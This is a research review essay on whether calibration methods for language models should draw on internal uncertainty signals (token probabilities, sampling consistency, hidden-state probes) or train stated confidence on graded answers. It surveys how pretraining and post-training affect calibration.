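# Should Calibration Methods Use the Uncertainty Language Models Already Hold?

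## What does it mean for a model to hold uncertainty that it does not express?

People now ask large language models factual questions in medicine, law and everyday life. The models answer fluently whether they are right or wrong, and when a user asks how sure they are, the confidence they state is usually too high. Calibration research tries to make stated confidence match accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence are right.

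One broad approach to calibration tries to extract signs of doubt that are already present in the computation behind an answer but missing from the reply. The other uses feedback on which answers were right to train the model to produce a trustworthy estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Choosing between them requires some idea of what "signs of doubt" could be in a program, which depends on how the model produces a reply.

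### How doubt drops out of a reply

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text it keeps a hidden state, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers updates that list step by step. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

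$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A selection rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the whole procedure runs again for the next one.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to "Canberra" and 0.31 to "Sydney" (invented numbers). Under greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing output, the model prints the most probable token, "Canberra". It would print the same word if the probability of "Canberra" were 0.99, so the user cannot tell the two cases apart.

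A model holds uncertainty that it does not express when its computation contains a quantity that is relevant to whether the answer is right, but the reply does not convey it. This definition does not require a theory of what models believe. Below, internal uncertainty means any doubt that an observer can measure from the output probabilities, the spread of repeated answers or the hidden states, whether or not the model reports it.

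### Where to measure it

Token probabilities are the source that takes the least extra computation, since the model computes them anyway. On a multiple-choice test, the probability of the answer's letter can serve as a confidence score. Free text is harder to score because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so extra words tend to lower it. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, add that synonyms split the probability between them. A model that puts 0.3 on "heart attack" and 0.3 on "myocardial infarction" has put 0.6 on one diagnosis, so the probability of either wording alone understates its confidence.

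A common workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compute P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")). The result still counts as internal uncertainty because the observer reads the probabilities, not the word the model outputs.

Repeated sampling deals with the wording problem differently. Ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the same answer returns. That share is the answer's self-consistency. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that works on meanings. A language model or a smaller specialised tool compares the sampled answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all land together. Writing $p(c)$ for the share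 of samples in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

If eight of ten differently worded replies mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy over meanings is 0.50 (in natural logarithms). An entropy over the exact strings would count ten different answers and give 2.30, which badly overstates the doubt. In an example of real doubt from Farquhar and colleagues, the model is asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets and sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

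This measure has the considerable advantage of not requiring graded answers, but it takes about ten times the computation. It also depends on the sampling settings, because the model gives the same answer every time when all randomness is switched off. And it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. A wrong answer with high internal confidence is a confident error, which no method that relies only on the model's own uncertainty will catch.

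Hidden states come earlier in the computation than either of these. A hidden state is not itself a confidence score, and someone has to find out which combination of its numbers goes with being right. That is the job of a probe, a small classifier or regression which in its simplest form computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers typically grade the model's answers to a large set of questions and fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ comes out high for the right ones. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, print a real case from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The question was which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York and put its confidence at 85. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe's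 score for York was 0.665: still too high, but less so.

In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) put these sources in order. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine the spread of meanings, so each step can lose information but cannot add any. This favors reading hidden states, but the information in them can be hard to extract. The usual probe needs graded answers and has to find its signal among everything else the hidden state encodes.

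It is also unclear what a successful probe has found. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) fitted probes to hidden states taken before the model had written anything, to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 factual settings, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. Deeper layers scored higher, though picking the best of 21 depths inflates their scores. A probe may therefore be detecting that a question looks hard. Whether that counts as the model's own uncertainty is partly a matter of definition, and a user who only wants to know which answers to check may not care.

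### Stated confidence is text

Stated confidence, whether a number or a word such as "probably", is text that the model generates the same way as the rest of its reply. When a reply ends with "Confidence: 90%", nothing in the calculation requires the 90 to reflect the 0.62 the model assigned to "Canberra". Kapoor and colleagues observe that even a perfect imitator of human writing would inherit human miscalibration, since most people judge their own accuracy badly on unfamiliar tasks.

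*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistant models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, when a prompt only asks for a percentage. Ghosh and colleagues found much the same in five Qwen2.5 models, which stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies.

They then let the models either answer the same questions, for +1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. Passing scores better on average only when the chance of being right is below two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90% confidence or more. Across questions, the stated percentage correlated at only 0.13 with a five-step verbal scale from "certain" to "no idea". Stated confidence may therefore not measure any one thing.

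One explanation for this pattern, the readout failure hypothesis, is that the model computes a good uncertainty signal but does not express it in its reply. Poor stated confidence alone cannot establish this, since a model with no useful signal would show it too. The hypothesis needs evidence that some internal measure does better than stated confidence, and "better" can mean at least two things.

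### Scoring a confidence score

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A score can have either without the other, as ten hypothetical answers, six right and four wrong, illustrate. Each answer has a self-consistency score from ten samples, a stated confidence, and a constant score of 0.6.

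| Answer | Outcome | Self-consistency | Stated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 3 | right | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 6 | right | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 7 | right | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |

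Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The stated scores form two groups of five. Accuracy is 0.8 in the group at 0.95, a gap of 0.15, and 0.4 in the group at 0.85, a gap of 0.45, so the ECE is 0.30. For self-consistency, both gaps are zero, so the ECE is also zero.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For self-consistency, the score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.20. The Brier score is attractive for training because it rewards honest reporting. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest exactly when $q = p$. Statisticians call a measure with this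 property a proper scoring rule.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under self-consistency, the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the same in 10 and lower in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
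| Stated | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant score is an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). It is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers are right, but it is useless for deciding which ones to trust. It still gets a better Brier score than the stated confidence. Self-consistency also has an ECE of zero, but it does help users choose. A user who keeps only answers 1 to 5 gets 80% right instead of 60%, but loses two correct answers and still keeps answer 5, which is a confident error.

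The stated scores in the example rank the answers in the same order as self-consistency, so they are easy to fix. Replacing 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.85 with 0.4 makes the two columns identical. Post-hoc rescaling makes this kind of correction by fitting a curve to some graded answers and applying it to new ones. But if the model had stated 95% for all ten answers, a curve could at best change every score to 0.6, the same useless constant as before. For this reason, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) classifies scores stuck at the ceiling as invalid measurements that should be screened out before calibration.

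Real models seem to fall between those cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines four models. Rescaling cut the ECE of their stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032. The AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the internal measure, and no order-preserving rescaling can close that gap.

Splitting the Brier score into parts separates the two properties. The score equals the calibration error (in squared form), minus the resolution, which is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the average, plus a constant set by the overall accuracy. In the example, the constant is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and self-consistency has a resolution of 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.20.

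Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the scores and made this split for the 842 questions that had all three kinds. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement between samples. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, at 0.147 against 0.171, with the probe at 0.152. Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%, much as the constant 0.6 does. Choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the least informative of the three. Of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test uncertainty against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures such as AUROC, so comparisons across papers need similar care.

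All these measures compare a score with the facts. Faithfulness, as Yona and colleagues use the term, instead compares stated confidence with internal confidence. A model that stated 0.8 for answer 5 would be perfectly faithful, because 0.8 matches its internal confidence, but it would still be wrong.

### The dispute

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, state the first position most bluntly. They treat bad stated confidence as a failure to read out information the model already has, and think researchers should stop asking how to teach calibration and instead ask, "how do we correct the readout?" Their method fits a probe to estimate how likely the model is to be right. It then steers the model by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states during generation, which pushes the stated number towards the probe's estimate.

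The title of Kapoor and colleagues' paper announces the opposite view. They argue that prompting does not produce good calibration and that a model needs training on graded examples of its own answers. They add small trainable matrices, known as LoRA adapters, to a frozen model and fit them to predict correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, go further and change the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess pays as much as a well-founded answer. Theirs subtracts the Brier penalty:

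$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. A wrong answer at 0.95 confidence now gets a reward of −0.90, while the same answer at 0.4 gets −0.16. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) still divides the field into methods that use internal information and methods that work on the stated confidence.

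Some methods train a model to express the uncertainty that a probe reads from hidden states. Xi and colleagues fit a probe, replace the confidence numbers in the model's own sampled answers with the probe's scores, and fine-tune a model on the edited text. After that, nobody needs access to hidden states.

| Method | Stays frozen | Fitted part | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, or asking for a number | whole model | nothing | none |
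| Self-consistency, semantic entropy | whole model | nothing | none |
| Rescaling an existing score | whole model | a curve from score to probability | right/wrong |
| Probe | whole model | a small classifier | usually right/wrong |
| Probe plus steering (Miao and Ungar) | all weights | probe, steering vector, rule for its strength | right/wrong, plus the model's own stated confidence |
| Probe scores as training text (Xi and colleagues) | the probe, once fitted | the model's weights | right/wrong, through the probe |
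| Fine-tuning on graded answers (Kapoor and colleagues) | original weights | adapter matrices | right/wrong |
| Reinforcement learning with a Brier term (Damani and colleagues) | nothing | the model's weights | right/wrong |

The last column of the table makes the two camps appear to differ less than their slogans suggest. A probe that reads out what the model "already has" is normally trained on the same right-and-wrong labels that the other camp uses. It may not always need fewer of them. Xi and colleagues fitted their probe on 10,000 graded questions, while Kapoor and colleagues report that a thousand graded examples were enough for fine-tuning to beat their baselines. This comparison is only suggestive, because a team may use more examples than it needs. Only the methods in the first two rows use no grading. Ghosh and colleagues' probes come close, since they learned from the model's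 disagreement with itself, but their scores went through a calibration step afterwards.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3-8B before and after training on calibrated confidence, and concluded that the training had mainly sharpened the late step from hidden states to the stated number. If that holds generally, training on outcomes is one way to correct that step.

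A linear probe can only reweight what the frozen network has already computed, so if it predicts correctness on questions unlike those it was fitted to, that information was already in the network. But fine-tuning can build new features, so its success doesn't show whether it uncovered an existing signal or created one.

Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on the frozen model with training through the model, using the same graded answers. The probe beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended ones required training through the model. This is evidence for teaching, though a probe on a different layer might have done better. Their probe used the last layer, as did the one Damani and colleagues used for comparison, and Xi and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers carried over to new datasets better than probes nearer the output.

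## Is the signal there before post-training, and what does post-training do to it?

A method can only uncover doubt that is already in the model, so the dispute depends partly on what the model is like before developers turn it into an assistant. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large collection of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything after that: instruction tuning on example conversations, preference training on judgments about which of two replies is better, and reinforcement learning. If usable doubt exists without special training, it should show up in base models, and the pretraining objective gives a reason to expect it there.

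### Why next-token prediction rewards calibrated probabilities

At every position in the training text, the model pays a penalty of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in contexts of a certain kind one token follows a share $p$ of the time and a single alternative follows otherwise. A model that gives the first token probability $q$ pays on average

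$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to $q$ is $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=p$. With $p=0.7$, the expected loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.61 for a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 and 0.93 for one that assigns 0.95. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily because the penalty has no upper limit.

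*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the general result that the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's and is zero only when the two are identical.

The argument has limits. Its $p$ is a frequency in text, so if most web pages repeat a myth, the best next-token prediction gives the myth a high probability. The argument also concerns tokens, whereas users care about answers.

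### The early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the early large tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave multiple-choice questions to base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability each model assigned to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Calibration also depended on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

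For open questions, the model proposed an answer and was then asked whether that answer was correct. P(True) is the probability it gave to "True". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated, and extra examples seemed to help mainly with calibration, less with telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the model could largely rank right answers above wrong ones without examples, and that the examples taught it which probabilities to assign.

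P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, judged before it proposes an answer. The model had to be trained to predict it. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, graded them, and fine-tuned the model with an extra output to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.86. With only this trivia training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on grade-school word problems and 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Adding arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.85 on LAMBADA and to 0.75 on the word problems, which were still left out of training.

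So the same paper supports both sides, since P(True) can be measured in a base model without further training, while P(IK) is learned from graded answers and transfers unevenly. Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. They compared two similarly capable models with different pretraining data, and each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

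A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included two plots that are still the standard illustration of how post-training affects calibration. Both use part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and compare the probability the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. Confidence generally matched accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards. The same post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so it did not simply make the model less reliable.

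Few developers have published calibration plots like OpenAI's since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine more recent releases or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Nearly everything known about how post-training changes calibration therefore comes from open models, most of them far smaller than the systems people use.

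### From tokens to meanings

The log-loss argument best covers single-token answers, such as a letter on a multiple-choice test. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether base models are also calibrated over the meanings of free-text answers.

Their procedure is a version of self-consistency. They show the model five solved examples and a question, then sample 50 answers at temperature 1. (The temperature $T$ divides the scores $z_i$ before the softmax, so a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and higher values flatten them.) They then reduce each answer to its meaning. A text pattern extracts the result from most answers to mathematics problems, and a second language model extracts and groups the rest. The most common meaning is the model's answer, and its share of the 50 samples is the confidence. A model is semantically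 calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

Pretraining never scores whole answers by meaning, so it is not obvious why this should hold. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose is that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy improvement unused. Suppose that on some set of questions a model's confidence is $c=0.7$ and its accuracy is $a=0.6$. Now multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that all probabilities again sum to one. The average loss changes by

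$$\log(ce^{\tau}+1-c)-a\tau$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau=0$ is $c-a$, so some small adjustment lowers the loss unless confidence equals accuracy. In the example, the best adjustment lowers confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is plausible because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise, but only weaker versions have been proved so far.

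Whether the improvement is easy depends on whether the model can forecast its answers before it starts writing. To make every "Paris" answer slightly less likely, the model has to adjust its first token, so it must be able to compute from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It doesn't need to be able to compute which answer is right. A base model should therefore be calibrated where it can forecast its own answers, and may not be where it can't. Researchers can test this prediction without an answer key.

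The results, from more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two factual datasets, mostly fit the prediction. Nearly all the base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Neither model size nor answer style made a visible difference, although size did in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, broke the pattern on mathematics. This is consistent with the theory, since a model that still has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer. Surprisingly, though, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. The same models were calibrated on the same problems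 when they had to answer immediately, although they were right less often.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a grade-school problem alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the adapter could do this well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This is a correlation across five model sizes and three answer styles on one dataset, but it supports the mechanism as well as the general finding.

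The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data, and the team would expect it to fail on popular misconceptions such as those in TruthfulQA. The study also measures only calibration, not how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### How rewards push probabilities towards certainty

Many of the post-trained models in the same study were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The theory applies only to training with log loss, so it does not predict this overconfidence, which needs its own explanation.

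A small calculation supplies most of it. Take a question on which answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B otherwise, and pay the model one point for a right answer. If it answers A with probability $q$, it earns on average

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

Log loss is lowest at $q=0.6$, but the reward here is highest at $q=1$. Matching the odds earns 0.52 points on average, while always answering A earns 0.60. Any advantage for A, however small, makes complete certainty the best choice under this reward.

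Xie and colleagues make this argument for the algorithms in common use. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning methods, weight each update by an "advantage", which measures how much better a sampled reply did than expected. A token with even a slight advantage gains probability in one update after another. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Its loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ is

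$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. For any one pair, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. Nothing in the formula marks the point at which the model has become confident enough.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe the result as preference collapse. After preference training, a model typically satisfies

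$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ as a reply to the prompt $x$. If 70% of raters prefer one reply, the model might favour it by 95 to 5. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same overconfidence appears in multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The preference-trained models they examined had an ECE of 0.14 to 0.20. But the inequality is about preferences, and they extend it to multiple-choice questions by generalising from what they observed. Even a model without any collapse would only have learned how often people like a reply, not how often it is true.

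In the cleanest comparison of training methods, Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (ordinary log-loss training on example replies), and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on the same seven tasks with each method. They found that GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable, while supervised training repaired it.

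Supervised fine-tuning may still contribute to miscalibration. Log loss only trains the model to match its training data, and example conversations usually contain one fluent, assured reply per question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhu and colleagues that named instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. Published assistants have usually been through several post-training stages, so comparing a base model with an assistant can rarely show which stage made calibration worse.

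In six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU of 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.11 to 0.42 for the post-trained assistants. Researchers normally test assistants with a chat template, the fixed layout of user and assistant turns, and base models without one. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the assistants both with and without the template. The template added less than 0.03 to the ECE on average, compared with 0.13 for post-training itself. Post-training also raised accuracy by a few points.

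### Does asking for a number get around the damage?

Early evidence suggested that post-trained models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with estimated answer probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for answer probabilities, and GPT-4's was 0.024 and 0.078. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, helped further. On science questions, asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.065.

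This result is some evidence against the readout failure hypothesis, which predicts that the internal measure will be better. But the internal measure was coarse. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed. The resulting score moves in steps of 0.1 and reaches 1.0 whenever all ten agree. Stated confidence also did better mainly because its overall level was closer to the models' accuracy. ChatGPT's stated and sampled scores were about equally good at identifying which trivia questions it got right, and for Llama-2-70B-Chat the sampled score was better at this on two of the three datasets.

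Newer studies read the probabilities directly from open models and find the opposite. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Easy, which covers school science, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. The table gives the ECE for both measures.

| Model | Test | Probabilities, base | Probabilities, tuned | Stated, base | Stated, tuned |
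|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.044 | 0.213 | 0.408 | 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.591 | 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.012 | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.051 | 0.152 | 0.249 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.330 | 0.085 |
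| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.166 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.159 |

Tuning made the probabilities less well calibrated in all nine cases, but they were still at least as well calibrated as stated confidence. Stated confidence improved in six cases because the base models' stated confidence had often been far too low, and tuning raised it. On ARC-Easy, Llama's stated confidence averaged 49% before tuning and 90% after, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. On MMLU, a similar rise from 48% to 92% left it well above its accuracy of 68%.

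Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a similar ordering. In every version of their six models, P(True) had a lower ECE than a stated percentage. However, they asked about all four options for each question, which penalizes a model for calling several of them likely. The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it came from a user, by an average of 16 points for P(True) and 18 for stated percentages.

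The newer studies don't refute the results of Tian and colleagues, who tested large commercial models on free-text questions rather than smaller open models on multiple choice. For a user who can only sample a few replies from a closed model, asking it for a numerical confidence may still be the better option.

In the broadest comparison so far, post-training changed models' internal probabilities as well as the confidence they stated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification and two free-text tasks. The instruction-tuned models generally had higher stated confidence and higher answer probabilities, with the probabilities often close to 1. By contrast, removing the request for a confidence score from the prompt had little effect on the probabilities.

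Stated confidence was less well calibrated in the tuned models (average ECE 0.287) than in the base models (0.191). Some of that gap may come from the prompts. The base models saw two solved examples with confidences between 4 and 6 out of 10, which probably lowered the confidence they stated, while the tuned models got different instructions. The correlation between stated confidence and answer probability is a more reliable result. Across individual questions it averaged only 0.135, and it was no lower in the tuned models (0.172) than in the base models (0.118), a difference that could be chance. The mismatch between the two measures therefore seems to exist already in base models, which makes it hard to attribute to post-training alone.

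### Erased, rescaled or unreported

To say that post-training "suppresses" a base model's uncertainty leaves open what has happened to it, and the possibilities call for different repairs.

In the mildest case, training has rescaled the signal. All the probabilities are too extreme, but answers that are less likely to be correct still get lower ones, so a single correction can restore calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in an assistant trained on human preferences. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three tests. With two possible answers, that correction turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.90 into 0.71. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo, and developers now use far more of it than they did in 2022.

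More recent models still show part of the pattern. Across five open assistants, Xie and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 and average ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26, so confidence was useful for ranking answers even where it was miscalibrated. However, Xie and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, and post-training may have made the ranking less accurate.

A signal is erased when the model no longer ranks good answers above bad ones. How much is lost depends partly on how confidence is measured. Suppose training leaves one answer at a probability of 0.99 and another at 0.9999. Token probabilities still show the difference, but ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time for the first answer and almost always for the second, so the difference practically disappears under sampling. This may be why rescaling did so little for the sampled scores of Tian and colleagues.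 On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE after fitting a temperature was still 0.180 for sampled answers, compared with 0.084 for stated confidence.

Direct evidence that post-training erases the signal would be a drop, from base model to assistant, in how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Few studies report this comparison. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which runs model-written programs against tests, reports that instruction tuning raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92. Tuning also made DeepSeekCoder more confident in its failing programs, but it slightly improved the ranking. AUROC rose from below 0.5, where failing programs tended to get higher scores than passing ones, to about 0.57, which is still a weak signal.

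The remaining possibility, the readout failure hypothesis, is that the signal is intact but the model doesn't report it. The weak correlations that Zhang and colleagues found fit this hypothesis, as does the advantage of probabilities over stated confidence in the table above. Readout failure and rescaling can also occur together, since an assistant's probabilities may be too high and its stated confidence may not reflect them.

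If post-training has only rescaled the signal, a fitted curve is enough to correct it. If the model still has the signal but doesn't report it, the model needs a better way to express it in its reply. If post-training has erased the signal, it has to come from another source. BaseCal, for example, uses the base model to score the assistant's answers, which is only possible when the developer has released the base model.

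## Do hidden states reveal more than the model's own output?

A developer who can't rely on an assistant's stated confidence can read its output probabilities or train a probe on its hidden states. The probe takes more work, so it is worth training only if it does clearly better than the output probabilities.

The hidden states determine the output, so an ideal probe could never do worse than the output does. Real probes can. For a yes-or-no question, the model's preference is the margin between two token scores:

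$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}})\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state after the last layer, and $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens. This expression is already a linear probe of the form $w\cdot h+b$, with $b=0$ and weights from the model's training. A new probe can use a different layer and different weights, but it has to learn them from a few dozen to a few thousand graded answers.

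### The case for hidden knowledge

Much of this research goes back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which argued that a model has to represent whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. For example, a text is more likely to mention an old misconception after the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth".

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and recorded the hidden states of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, as each model processed them. They then trained a small neural network to tell true from false, always testing it on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, it labelled 71% of the sentences correctly for OPT and 83% for Llama. When they instead prompted OPT with a few labelled examples and compared its probabilities for "true" and "false", accuracy was only 54%. They had already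 moved the cut-off to the average to correct for OPT's lean towards "true", so a simple bias can't explain the poor result.

They also explained how a model could write a falsehood that its hidden states mark as false. The model writes one token at a time and can't go back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. GPT-4 continued that phrase with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest.

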